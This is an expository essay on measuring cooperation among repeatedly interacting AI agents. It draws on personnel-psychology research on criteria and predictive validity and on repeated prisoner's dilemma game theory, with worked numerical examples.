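# Immediate and long-run measures of cooperation between AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly

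## What counts as success, and when it is measured

An AI agent that bargains, buys or sells on someone's behalf may meet a partner once or a thousand times. Most such agents are LLM agents, which are large language models set up to pursue a goal by taking actions such as making offers or placing orders. A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a large amount of it. Researchers test how cooperative these agents are. Whether a test score predicts anything depends on which outcome it is compared with and when that outcome is measured.

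A hypothetical purchasing agent buys packaging for a small manufacturer whose monthly bill at list price is $10,000. The agent threatens to leave and gets 18% off, which saves the manufacturer $1,800 a month for three months. Then the supplier tires of the account and ends it, and the agent has to buy elsewhere at 5% above list. A milder hypothetical agent asks the same supplier for 6% off, gets it, and keeps the supplier all year.

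On the day of signing, the hard bargainer looks three times as good as the milder agent. After three months it has saved $5,400 and the milder agent $1,800, but its supplier has just left. After six months the hard bargainer is still ahead, by $3,900 to $3,600. The milder agent overtakes it in the seventh month. By the end of the year, the hard bargainer has saved $900 and the milder agent $7,200.

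What to measure and when to measure it are separate questions. An evaluator who counts money saved would still hire the hard bargainer at month six, although one who counts suppliers kept would have turned against it at month three. The two questions are easy to confuse because savings tend to appear early and effects on relationships late, but either can be measured early or late. For example, an evaluator can ask the supplier on the day of signing whether it would deal with this buyer again, and can add up the money after a year.

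### Criterion and predictive validity

Personnel psychologists faced this problem a century ago with job applicants. They called the outcome used to check a test the criterion. *Procedures in employment psychology* (Bingham and Freyd, 1926) listed some possible criteria: quantity and quality of output, rate of advancement, and length of service. An employer can measure each one and compare it with the test's prediction. The tests were attractive because a few hours of testing might replace a long period of observation. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992), a review of the literature from 1917 on, describes criteria as measures intended to capture how individuals differ in their behaviour at work. An outcome that is the same for every agent is therefore no use as a criterion, however important it is.

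Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a criterion that one measures later. Schmidt (1998) calls it the most important property of an assessment method from the practical point of view. The usual way to express it is a correlation. If agent *i* has test score *x*ᵢ and criterion score *y*ᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all agents, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

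The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1. At 1, all the agents fall on a rising straight line. At 0, the test scores do not improve a straight-line forecast, and below 0, agents with better test scores tend to do worse afterwards. If r = .40, the best straight-line forecast for an agent one standard deviation above the average on the test is .40 of a standard deviation above the average on the criterion. The correlation does not reflect the general level of the scores, so if every agent's savings fell by half over the year, r would be unchanged.

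It follows that a test has no single validity. It has one for each criterion and each date. Given many agents like the two buyers above, a test of hard bargaining would correlate positively with savings at month six and negatively with savings at month twelve, and both figures would be correct. (Whether the ranking of human workers really shifts over time like this is the matter of a long quarrel among psychologists about "dynamic criteria".)

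An immediate criterion is an outcome available when a deal or test episode ends, such as the price, the points, or whether the agents reached an agreement. A long-run criterion is an outcome that takes many interactions or a long time to show.

### The ultimate criterion

Neither of these is quite what we ultimately care about. In *Problems and Techniques*, a report on selecting aircrew for the US Army Air Forces, Thorndike (1947) divided criteria into immediate, intermediate and ultimate. The ultimate criterion is the complete final goal. For a bombardier, it might be to drop every bomb in combat as precisely as possible on the target, though even that is incomplete, because the bombardier also had to fire a gun. The immediate criterion is the first result available, such as passing or failing preflight school or primary flight training. Intermediate criteria fall between the two and include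 results in advanced training, gunnery scores and the ratings of superior officers. Thorndike later turned the report into a textbook, *Personnel selection* (1949).

Thorndike classed superiors' ratings as intermediate criteria, even when an officer gave them in a combat theatre, because the ultimate criterion was how well a man fought and the ratings were only evidence of that. In this scheme, a supplier's renewal or an agent's good reputation after a year is also an intermediate criterion, since measuring something late does not make it ultimate. The manufacturer wants things that neither measure covers, such as packaging that does not split.

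When selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage may also serve as a predictor for a later one (Bechtoldt, 1951). The 18% discount is a criterion for any test the agent took before it started work, and a possible predictor of whether the supplier will still be there in month four. Someone has to check how well it predicts that, and whether larger discounts go with the supplier staying or leaving.

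Thorndike thought that measures could not in practice be validated by correlating them with the ultimate criterion, because the complete ultimate criterion "is never available". People choose the ultimate criterion on rational grounds, by arguing about what the work is for, and then judge a measure relevant so far as it calls for the same knowledge, skills and aptitudes as the final task. Correlations among the intermediate measures help a little. If gunnery scores and officers' ratings agree, each is some evidence for the other. But relevance is still finally a matter of judgement, and the quality of that judgement depends on how well the judge knows the job.

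Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, describes the same problem more than forty years later. A test can be checked against a criterion, but there is generally no empirical standard for checking the criterion itself. She says a measure can be contaminated, meaning it picks up something it should not, or deficient, meaning it misses something it should include. The discount is deficient because it leaves out the supplier's willingness to continue, and contaminated because it is larger if the supplier happened to need cash that week.

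A test can predict a partly relevant criterion well and still be worthless for the real goal. Thorndike gives the case of a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school well but is useless for picking combat gunners, because it predicts only the part of the grades that has nothing to do with combat. Similarly, suppose the size of a discount is the sum of an agent's knowledge of the market and its readiness to bully, that the two are independent and vary equally from agent to agent, and that only knowledge benefits the manufacturer in the long run. The discount then correlates .71 (one divided by the square root of two) with each of them, so it tracks the long-run benefit well, and a test that measures only readiness to bully predicts the discount well. But that test's correlation with the long-run benefit is zero, or negative if bullying drives suppliers away. Anyone who uses an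 early measurement in place of a late one, as a surrogate outcome, takes this risk.

### Three outcomes that take time

For agents that deal with each other repeatedly, the long-run criteria of most interest are reputation, continuation and retaliation cycles. Measuring each one requires an event that someone can record.

Reputation is what others, including people and agents who have never dealt with an agent, believe about it from its past conduct. Researchers can't observe these beliefs directly, so they record actions that result from them. A former partner might leave a rating, or a stranger who has read the agent's record might offer it worse terms than a newcomer with no record would get. The worse offer is more telling because it harms the agent, but it takes longer to observe. A deal has to end, a partner has to report on it, and a third party has to read the report and make a choice.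 This can happen within a few rounds in a simulation, but among businesses it may take weeks or months, and longer if few partners report.

Continuation is whether both parties go on dealing with each other when they could stop. It is recorded as a renewal, a repeat order or a departure, with its date. The earliest valid measurement comes at the first chance to leave, so a supplier's presence in month four of a twelve-month contract is not evidence of continuation. Employers have long used an equivalent measure for staff, and Bingham and Freyd recommended staying in the job for at least six months, or some other suitable period, as a clear-cut criterion.

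With a yes-or-no event like this one, the length of the follow-up window (the period after the test in which researchers record outcomes) affects the correlation even when the test and the relationships stay the same. Suppose a test correlates .50 with the underlying strength of a relationship, which is normally distributed, and the weakest relationships break first. If half the partners have left when the window closes, the correlation between the test and staying is about .40. If only one in ten has left, it is about .29.

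A retaliation cycle is a run of mutual punishment in which each side answers the other's last hostile move. The standard setting for studying it is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the points are as follows (A's first, then B's):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
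| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, each copying the other's last move, and A defects once in the first round while B cooperates. A gets 5 points and B gets 0. In the second round each copies the other, so B defects, A cooperates, and the scores are reversed. They keep alternating this way until one of them breaks the pattern, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. An observer who stops after the first round sees only that A has the highest score the game allows. After the second round, the observer has seen a defection and a retaliation, which might be the end of it. The cycle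 becomes visible only in the third round, when A defects in response to B's defection, and it takes more rounds to measure how long the cycle lasts and how many points the players lose. The observer must also record the order of the moves, because the total number of defections doesn't show who was responding to whom.

### Drawbacks of waiting

The aircrew research gives reasons for caution about measuring as late as possible. Thorndike observed that ultimate criteria, even when obtainable in principle, tend to be distant in time and place and mixed up with other influences. Combat records arrived late in the war, and they were incomplete and not in a uniform format. The samples also shrank over time, so the psychologists had to test about 2,000 men to follow 1,000 into pilot training. Agents also drop out of long studies, and if those that quarrel with their partners drop out first, the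 late measurements cover only the agents that remain.

Even performance in the air could be nearly all noise. In one bombing experiment, researchers controlled the aeroplane, pilot, bombsight, altitude and length of the run, and correlated students' accuracy on one set of drops with their accuracy on another. Across five such comparisons, each with about 90 students, the correlations ran from −.08 to .18. Navigators' errors in fixing their position on different missions had correlations from −.16 to .13. Gun-camera scores were much more consistent, with correlations mostly between .4 and .8, though in groups of only 16. This noise limits how strongly any test can correlate with the criterion. If a criterion correlates only .16 with a repetition of itself, a test that measured the underlying skill perfectly would correlate with it at .40, the square root of .16.

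How serious this problem is depends on where the outside influences come from. Thorndike argued that chance variation weakens a correlation, which a larger sample can make up for, whereas irrelevance and bias can produce a stable but false result. A fire at one supplier's warehouse is chance variation. If all the hard bargainers worked in an industry where suppliers were failing anyway, that would be bias, and adding more such cases would only make the false result seem more certain. A noisy late criterion can therefore still be more useful than a precise early one of doubtful relevance, provided there are enough agents and the disturbances affect them evenly.

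The result of a relationship also depends on both agents, so a patient supplier can make its customer look cooperative. Crews that bombed by radar presented the same problem. Their results depended on the bombardier, the radar observer, the navigator and the pilot, and nobody could separate those contributions while the crew stayed together. Thorndike's remedy was to rotate crew members. For agents, the equivalent is to pair each one with several partners and each partner with several agents.

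Finally, the immediate outcome may matter for its own sake. A man who failed primary training would never fly in combat, however well he might have done there, and Gottfredson points out that the ability to get through training is important in itself because training is expensive. The hard bargainer's $5,400 was also worth having in itself. A manufacturer that plans to shut down in four months, or is buying a single machine from a firm it will never deal with again, has good reason to judge its agent by the price.

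## Personnel research: does the ranking of workers hold over time?

Industrial psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether workers change rank over time, as the invented hard bargainer and milder agent do in the seventh month. They use the term "dynamic criteria" for the claim that performance changes over time, that the ranking of individuals changes, or that the correlation between performance and a test changes. The people they studied drove taxis, sewed garments, trained as pilots and sat examinations. Hardly any of them bargained for a living, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy, though the methods and the mistakes carry over better.

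### Taxi drivers

Ghiselli and Brown (1949), in *The prediction of accidents of taxicab drivers*, compared the scores of 67 drivers on eight paper-and-pencil tests and an interest inventory with the accidents they had in their first five weeks of employment. The dotting and tapping tests predicted accidents best, with correlations of .35 and .47. These figures cover only five weeks, and drivers who are still learning the streets may crash for different reasons from those who have driven them for years.

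In *Dimensional problems of criteria* (1956), Ghiselli argued that performance has several dimensions in three respects. A worker can be good at one part of a job and poor at another at the same time (static dimensionality). The parts that matter can shift as the worker gains experience (dynamic dimensionality), and two workers can be equally valuable for different reasons (individual dimensionality). In *Three Sources of Criterion Variance*, Inn, Hulin and Tucker (1972) found evidence of all three. They concluded that psychologists' usual handling of criteria discarded differences in performance that have a cause and are not just noise.

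The best-known early evidence of change over time comes from another study of taxi drivers. Ghiselli and Haire (1960), in *The validation of selection tests in the light of the dynamic character of criteria*, followed 56 new drivers for 18 weeks and measured their performance by the fares they took. The tests that best predicted fares at the start were not the ones that best predicted how much a driver improved. A company that checks its tests after three weeks could therefore keep the wrong tests and hire the wrong drivers.

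The sample is small for a conclusion like that. With 56 drivers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .13, so two equally good tests will often swap places from one period to the next by chance. Growth is also an awkward thing to predict. Suppose drivers' earnings vary equally early and late. If a test correlates r₁ with early earnings and r₂ with late earnings, and early and late earnings correlate ρ with each other, then the test's correlation with the gain is

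(r₂ − r₁) / √[2(1 − ρ)]

Suppose ρ, the correlation between early and late earnings, is .50. A test that correlates .40 with early earnings and .30 with late earnings then correlates −.10 with growth. A second test correlates .05 with early earnings and .20 with late earnings, so it correlates .15 with growth. An employer who judged the tests by growth would keep the second, even though the first predicts late earnings better. Someone who cares how well an AI agent ends up doing can make the same mistake by asking which test predicts its improvement.

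### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985), in *The concept of dynamic criteria*, pointed out that psychologists had been using the term for three different things: a change in the group's average performance, a change in a test's validity, and a change in the rank order of the workers. Here are five invented workers and the number of units each makes in a day:

| Worker | Test score | Week 1 | Week 10 | Week 20 |
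|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | 38 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| C | 50 | 32 | 42 | 34 |
| D | 55 | 24 | 34 | 46 |
| E | 60 | 36 | 46 | 38 |
| Average | 50 | 28 | 38 | 38 |

Between weeks 1 and 10, every worker's output rises by ten units. The average rises by more than a third and nobody's rank changes. Between weeks 10 and 20, the average stays the same, but D goes from fourth to first and E from first to third. The correlation between output in weeks 10 and 20 is −.50, so workers who did well in week 10 tended to do badly in week 20. The test correlates .50 with output in each of the three weeks.

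So a test's validity, meaning its correlation with workers' performance scores, can stay the same while the workers change rank. Validity can't change, however, if every worker's score stays the same number of standard deviations above or below the average.

Rank-order stability is the degree to which individuals keep their relative positions from one period to another, usually measured by the correlation between their performance in the two periods. Using a purchasing agent's first-month savings as a stand-in for the year's requires high rank-order stability, and picking agents by a test requires the test to remain valid, but neither requires average performance to stay the same.

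### Are the changes real?

Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander then reviewed the published studies. They thought that statistical artifacts, such as unreliability and restriction of range, could account for most of the apparent decline in validity.

Unreliability is noise in the criterion, like that in the aircrews' bombing scores. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise. Suppose a test correlates .50 with performance in the first month. If the reliability of the performance measure drops from .80 to .45 by the sixth month, perhaps because a different supervisor now does the ratings, the correlation drops to about .38, even though no worker has really overtaken another. Restriction of range is a narrowing of the differences between workers. If the weakest workers quit, and the spread of performance among those who remain is 60% of what it was, a correlation of .50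 becomes about .33. Both problems occur in ordinary workplaces, and dropout among AI agents could narrow the range in the same way.

Austin, Humphreys and Hulin replied in 1989 that this reanalysis missed the pattern in the data. Comparing coefficients two at a time is a weak test. In a sample of 56, a fall in validity from .40 to .20 is only slightly more than one standard error if the two figures come from separate groups, and it still would not reach conventional significance if both came from the same workers. A long series of steadily falling correlations is much harder to attribute to chance. Barrett and Alexander defended the original conclusion in a rejoinder the same year.

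Henry and Hulin argued in a review, *Stability of skilled performance across time* (1987), that validity declines over time in most areas of skilled performance, from reaction-time tasks to college grades. Ackerman (1989) disputed that the decline was so general. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, tried to settle the dispute with more data. They collected 41 articles containing 77 sequences, each with at least three correlations between a predictor and the same people's performance at successive times. The predictor was something like an ability test in 54 sequences and an earlier score on the performance measure itself in the other 23. They fitted a straight line to each sequence and took the difference between its ends.

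Validity declined in 44 of the 54 prediction sequences and in all 23 of the others. The average decline in the prediction sequences was .15. These sequences lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years, and some of the others lasted as long as 60 years. Subjects included students and professional baseball players. The average correlation between a coefficient's size and its place in the sequence was −.80 for the prediction sequences and −.94 for the others. These correlations measure how regular the decline is, not how large, and the shortest sequences had only three points, which often fall near a line by chance. The sequences also overlap, because a study with several predictors supplied one for each predictor. Still, chance alone is very unlikely to explain a decline in 67 of the 77 sequences.

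To test the artifact argument, Hulin and colleagues corrected the correlations for changes in reliability and range where the articles gave enough information. They could make both corrections in 14 of the prediction sequences. If artifacts had caused the decline, the corrections should have made it shallower, but it became steeper in 12 of the 14.

The size of the corrected decline is much less certain. The mean was .60, the median .29, and the mean without the two most extreme cases .45. None of the studies in which validity rose had reported what the corrections required, so these figures come only from sequences that were already declining and can't fairly be compared with the average of .15 for the full collection. The reliabilities were also uncertain, because about 90% of the time the articles didn't report any. The researchers then estimated them from the correlation between adjacent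 trials, which counts any real change between two trials as noise. Overall, the evidence favours Hulin's view that validity tends to fall, but it doesn't establish how far it falls in a typical job.

In studies covering more than 20 law schools, the validity of the law school admission test fell steadily over the three years of the course, but the validity of students' undergraduate grades didn't. Both were predicting the same law-school grades, so if those grades had simply become noisier by the third year, both validities should have fallen. Predictors therefore don't all lose validity at the same rate, and a record of past work may stay predictive for longer than an aptitude test.

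Deadrick and Madigan (1990), in *Dynamic criteria revisited*, found a similar divergence in one factory job. They tracked the weekly performance of roughly 500 sewing-machine operators for about half a year. Over that time, the validity of cognitive ability as a predictor of performance rose, the validity of psychomotor ability (speed and control of movement) held steady, and the validity of prior experience fell. The fall for experience makes sense because newcomers can catch up with experienced workers. The rise for cognitive ability is harder to reconcile with a general law of decline, and suggests that changes in validity need to be examined separately for each predictor.

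### Why correlations shrink as the gap grows

The operators' performance in one week also correlated less with their performance in another the further apart the weeks were. This pattern turns up all over the literature, and a simple model produces it. Suppose a worker's relative position this month depends on last month's position plus some fresh influences, and on nothing older. In standard scores, with z for position, e for the fresh influences and φ for the correlation between adjacent months,

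zₜ₊₁ = φzₜ + √(1 − φ²) · eₜ₊₁

The correlation between two months that are k apart is then φᵏ. If φ is .90, the first four months correlate as follows:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Month 1** | 1.00 | .90 | .81 | .73 |
| **Month 2** | .90 | 1.00 | .90 | .81 |
| **Month 3** | .81 | .90 | 1.00 | .90 |
| **Month 4** | .73 | .81 | .90 | 1.00 |

Psychologists call this pattern a simplex, in which the correlations are highest next to the diagonal and lowest in the far corners. Performance in month 1 correlates only .31 with performance in month 12, but the ranking changes so little from one month to the next that an observer who compared only neighbouring months would think it almost fixed. A test's validity declines in the same way. If a test correlates .50 with performance in month 1, and is related to later performance only through that initial performance,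 its validity in month 12 is about .16.

Lin and Humphreys found roughly this pattern in real grades in *Predictions of Academic Performance in Graduate and Professional School* (1977). They calculated a separate average grade for each period for about 1,200 law students and about 1,200 graduate students in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A cumulative average would have hidden much of the change, since a student's final average includes the first-year grades. The correlations formed one simplex within the undergraduate years and another within the six semesters that followed. The students who did well in the first year of graduate study were generally not the same ones who did well in the third.

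Part of the difference between workers may be permanent while the rest fades. Early performance would then always help predict later performance, whereas the model implies that the correlation will eventually fall to nearly zero. If the permanent part makes up a share s of the variance, the correlation at gap k is s + (1 − s)φᵏ, which never drops below s.

A short study is unlikely to distinguish the two cases. With a permanent share of .40 and a fading part whose monthly correlation is .80, the correlations at gaps of one, two and three months are .88, .78 and .71. With no permanent share and a monthly correlation of .88, they are .88, .77 and .68. A study of a few hundred workers could not reliably detect these differences. At a gap of eleven months, the correlation is .45 with the permanent share and .25 without it. Lin and Humphreys did see signs of a permanent part. They found a common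 core that lasted through the undergraduate years and at least the first two graduate years, along with gradual change, but the core seemed to account for only a small share of the variance.

An evaluator can't safely infer from a month of data how stable a ranking of AI agents will be over a year. If the agents' savings in January correlate .90 with their savings in February, the evaluator knows that the ranking changes slowly, but not what it will eventually be.

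### Changing people or changing tasks

A ranking of workers can change over time because the workers change or because the work does. Fleishman (1960) defended the changing-task explanation, in which people's abilities stay much the same but practice changes which abilities the task requires, for example from understanding instructions as a trainee to manual speed as an expert. Alvares and Hulin (1972) argued for a changing-person explanation, in which the task requires the same abilities throughout but people acquire them at different rates, so old test scores no longer reflect their current abilities.

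An employer should retest workers from time to time if their ranking shifts because the people change. If it shifts because the task changes, repeating the same test wastes money, and the employer needs a different test that measures what the later work requires.

Psychologists use a method called postdiction to distinguish changes in people from changes in the task. They give the test at the end and correlate the scores with earlier performance. If people have changed, the scores should correlate best with the most recent performance and progressively less with older performance, the reverse of the pattern for a test given at the start. If the task has changed, the scores should correlate best with early performance, as they would for a test given at the start, because that is when the work called on what the test measures.

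Dunham (1974) tried this with a laboratory tracking task. As Hulin and colleagues report it, the test after training predicted the final trial better than the test before training did, so people had changed. But it didn't predict the final trial as well as the earlier test had predicted the first trial. Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no evidence that the task's requirements had changed. The second conclusion seems too strong, because something other than changing abilities had weakened the link between test and performance, and a change in what the task required would have had that effect.

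Grades support the changing-task explanation much more firmly. The graduate students in Lin and Humphreys's sample had taken the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, in their last year of college. Their scores on its general aptitude parts correlated better with their freshman grades, from three years earlier, than with their grades in the year of the test. The changing-person explanation predicts the opposite. Lin and Humphreys also estimated that these aptitudes are fairly stable over the undergraduate years, at about .9 after correction for measurement error. They thought people were changing as well, however, because scores on the advanced test correlated better with grades from the middle years. That test covers a student's own subject, such as physics, and knowledge of a subject can change a good deal even while general aptitude is stable.

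These correlations have their own weaknesses. Only about half of the graduate students had submitted test scores, and their undergraduate grades came from dozens of colleges with different standards. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, had more suitable data, with up to four consecutive years of high school test scores and then four years of college grades for the same students. They could vary the age of the test score while holding the year of the grades constant, or do the reverse. The age of the score had only a modest effect on the decline in validity, while changes in what determines performance from one college year to another had much stronger effects. For cognitive tests and college grades, then, changing tasks is the better explanation.

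Students may cause some of the change in their tasks themselves, because after the first year they choose different courses, and an A in one may take less ability than a B in another. In *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity of College Admissions Systems*, Berry and Sackett examined the effect of course choice with more than five million grades from 167,816 students. Test scores and high school grades accounted for 30 to 40% less variance in grade averages than in individual course grades. Grade averages make students look comparable even when they have done different work. The same problem arises with AI agents if they can choose to deal only with patient suppliers.

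Murphy proposed a more general account of how the demands of work change in *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989). Three years earlier, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge had published a model in which cognitive ability is the most important cause of job performance and its effect is stable over time. Murphy objected that ability matters most in transition stages, when workers are learning new tasks, and less when the tasks are familiar. If that is right, how well ability predicts performance depends less on how much time has passed than on how new the work is, and its predictive validity should recover when the work becomes new again.

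Something like that seems to happen when students move on to graduate school. Lin and Humphreys judged it highly probable that the admissions test was more closely related to first-year graduate grades than to grades from the final year of college, even though students took the test in that final year. The simplex broke at the same point. Each of the four undergraduate years predicted graduate grades about equally well, although the last year should have predicted them best if change were continuous. The law school data showed no such break, and later undergraduate years predicted better, but unpublished data from several other law schools didn't support that result. A purchasing agent might face a similar transition when it starts dealing with a new supplier or has its first dispute with an old one. A test of how it handles unfamiliar situations might predict well at those times and poorly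 during routine reorders.

Hulin and colleagues add a third possibility, which they credit to Humphreys. Workers compare themselves with the people around them, and those well below the group's average try harder while those well above it ease off. The ranking then becomes less stable even though neither ability nor the task has changed. This is an odd explanation for laboratory experiments, where the subjects hardly meet. Its practical consequence is also quite different from that of the other two. If everyone drifts towards the average of a well-chosen group, that average can stay above what unselected workers would achieve, so the selection test can remain useful after it stops correlating with performance within the group.

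Not everyone accepts that the decline matters for selection. College Board (2024), which owns the SAT admissions test, reports that adding SAT scores to high school grades improves predictions of college grades by a consistent amount through all four years. That improvement can stay level even if scores and high school grades together predict less well over time. The study also left out students who dropped out, because it required a college grade average for every year.

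Later work has moved away from asking whether criteria are dynamic at all. Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta, in *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, followed insurance salespeople over time and found systematic trends in performance that differed from person to person. These trends are more useful than a correlation because they show whose performance is rising and whose is falling. Steele-Johnson, Osburn and Pieper (2000), in *A Review and Extension of Current Models of Dynamic Criteria*, reviewed research from workplaces, laboratories and colleges and still described the debate as continuing. They proposed a model in which features of the task, the job and the organisation affect the stability of both performance and its relationship with ability. Sturman (2007), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, found that theories could help explain changes in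 performance but were far from explaining them unambiguously.

### An agent with fixed weights

Suppose an LLM agent's weights, the numbers its model learned in training, stay fixed for a year while its memory, partners and tasks change. (A provider that replaces the model during the year creates a separate problem.) If the agent takes the same test in January and December, with an empty memory both times, its scores should differ only because of randomness in its answers. The changing-person explanation, taken strictly, therefore doesn't apply, because a year of practice would change a human buyer but doesn't change the agent's weights.

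But an agent that works for months usually keeps a record of what it has done and reads it before acting. Hulin and colleagues describe ability as a person's current repertoire of relevant skills and knowledge, and reject the idea that it is a fixed capacity. On that definition, an agent's memory is part of its ability. Two agents with identical weights could behave quite differently after a few months if one's notes are mostly about suppliers' prices and the other's are mostly about quarrels. So the changing-person explanation does apply to the weights and memory together, and a test of the weights alone can go out of date.

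The changing-task explanation applies without that qualification. In January the purchasing agent has to find a supplier and agree on a price. In August its instructions may be identical, but it now has to resolve a late delivery with a supplier that remembers being threatened. The supplier's memory changes the task even if the agent has no memory of its own. I expect this to matter more for bargaining than for sewing, because sewing doesn't depend on how another party remembers being treated.

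An evaluator can separate these causes far more directly with AI agents than Dunham could with people. The evaluator can save each agent's memory in August, then run the August dispute twice, once with that memory and once with the empty memory the agent had in January. If both runs produce the same ranking, and it differs from January's, the new situation has changed the ranking. If only the run with empty memories reproduces January's ranking, the memories have changed it. However, an agent with no memory may look incompetent when a supplier mentions a deal the agent knows nothing about. Giving every agent the same short, neutral summary of the dealings so far would reduce that problem.

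A stable ranking can also be misleading. Sonnentag and Frese, in a review chapter called *Dynamic performance*, discuss vicious and positive cycles in which performance and its outcomes reinforce one another. An agent that happens to get an easy supplier in its first week may earn a good rating, attract better suppliers because of it, and stay near the top all year. Its early results would then predict its late results very well, but we would learn almost nothing from them about how it deals with others. Starting several copies of each agent in separate markets would test for this. If copies of the same agent finish as far apart as different agents do, the stable ranking mostly reflects luck in the first week.

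## Repeated-game theory: how the length of play changes which agent looks best

Rankings among taxi drivers and among law students changed over months or years, and psychologists still argue about why. In a repeated game, the ranking of two agents can reverse within three rounds even if neither agent changes, because their partner responds to what each of them did.

The simplest partner of this kind plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Suppose three agents each play the prisoner's dilemma against such a partner, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). One always defects, one always cooperates, and one alternates, defecting in the odd rounds and cooperating in the even ones. Their total points are:

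| Rounds played | Defector | Alternator | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 14 | 25 | 30 |

The defector gets 5 points in the first round, while its partner is still cooperating, and 1 in every later round. The cooperator gets 3 in every round. The defector leads the cooperator after one round, ties after two, and trails 14 to 30 after ten. The alternator defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. It has the highest score after three rounds, ties with the cooperator after five, and trails it from the sixth round on. An evaluator who stops after three rounds would pick the alternator, which trails the cooperator by 5 points after ten.

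The ranking also depends on whether the evaluator counts an agent's own points or its lead over its partner. After ten rounds, the defector has beaten its partner 14 to 9, while the cooperator has drawn 30 to 30. The defector keeps its 5-point lead however long they play, so an evaluator who counts matches won would rank it first at every length.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. Yet it won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In each, game theorists' programs played one another hundreds of times, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat won the second tournament even though all 63 entrants had seen the results of the first.

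### How likely another round has to be

Real partners rarely know how many rounds they will play. Game theorists usually model this with a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. If this probability is δ, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The same mathematics covers an endless match in which each round's points are worth δ times as much as the previous round's.

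Take first a partner who never forgives: it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Against this partner, the expected totals are

always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3), so cooperating is at least as good if the agent expects at least one more round on average.

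Because tit-for-tat is a more lenient partner, sustaining cooperation with it requires a longer expected future. An agent that has defected can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating once while its partner punishes it. It therefore loses only 3 points, in the next round, which occurs with probability δ. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. For any prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T > R > P > S, the two thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), and the threshold for tit-for-tat is always the larger of the two.

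Between the thresholds, an agent playing against tit-for-tat earns more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always doing either. At δ = .6, alternating earns 7.8 points on average, always cooperating 7.5, and always defecting 6.5. Above 2/3, always cooperating earns more than alternating or always defecting.

These are averages over many matches. At δ = 2/3, a third of matches end after one round, and in those a defector scores higher than a cooperator would. Only four in nine last at least three rounds, the number the cooperator needs to get ahead. An evaluator who runs only a handful of short matches could easily rank the wrong agent first.

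A single-deal test has a continuation probability of zero, so an agent that only maximizes its own points should defect. The same agent should cooperate with a partner it expects to meet twenty more times. A single deal can't distinguish an agent that always defects from one that would have cooperated if it had expected another round, even though the two would behave very differently by the second month of repeated deals.

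### What the folk theorem says

Agents that expect a long future still may not cooperate. Both thresholds assume a partner who starts by cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is to defect too, whatever the continuation probability. Two agents that always defect are therefore also in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Many other pairs of strategies are also in equilibrium. By the folk theorem, when the continuation probability is high enough, players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself alone (1 point a round here). They do this by following some pattern of moves, with each threatening to defect from then on if the other departs from it.

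The pattern need not be fair. Suppose A and B both cooperate for two rounds, then A defects in the third while B cooperates, and this repeats indefinitely. A averages 3.67 points a round and B averages 2. If the continuation probability is .9, B has no reason to deviate, because deviating would leave it with about 1 point a round. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, a study of people in repeated games, points out that one player gets more than the other in most of these equilibria.

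The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. The same agent could settle at 3 points a round with one partner and 1 point with another because of what happened in the first few rounds, and both results would be stable. A single match is therefore weak evidence about an agent, however many rounds it contains.

### Mistakes and retaliation cycles

When one tit-for-tat player defects against another, the two take turns defecting in retaliation and average 2.5 points a round. Their long-run average is lower if each player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. One such slip during mutual cooperation starts the alternation. While they alternate, the next slip is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation (if the player due to defect cooperates) or to make both defect (if the player due to cooperate defects). Once both are defecting, they continue until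 another slip returns them to alternating.

In the long run, they both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, only one cooperates in half, and both defect in a quarter. Each averages ¼ · 3 + ½ · 2.5 + ¼ · 1 = 2.25 points a round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that two players choosing at random would get the same average, and that the result holds for any error rate above zero and below one half. With a lower error rate, the players only take longer to reach this average.

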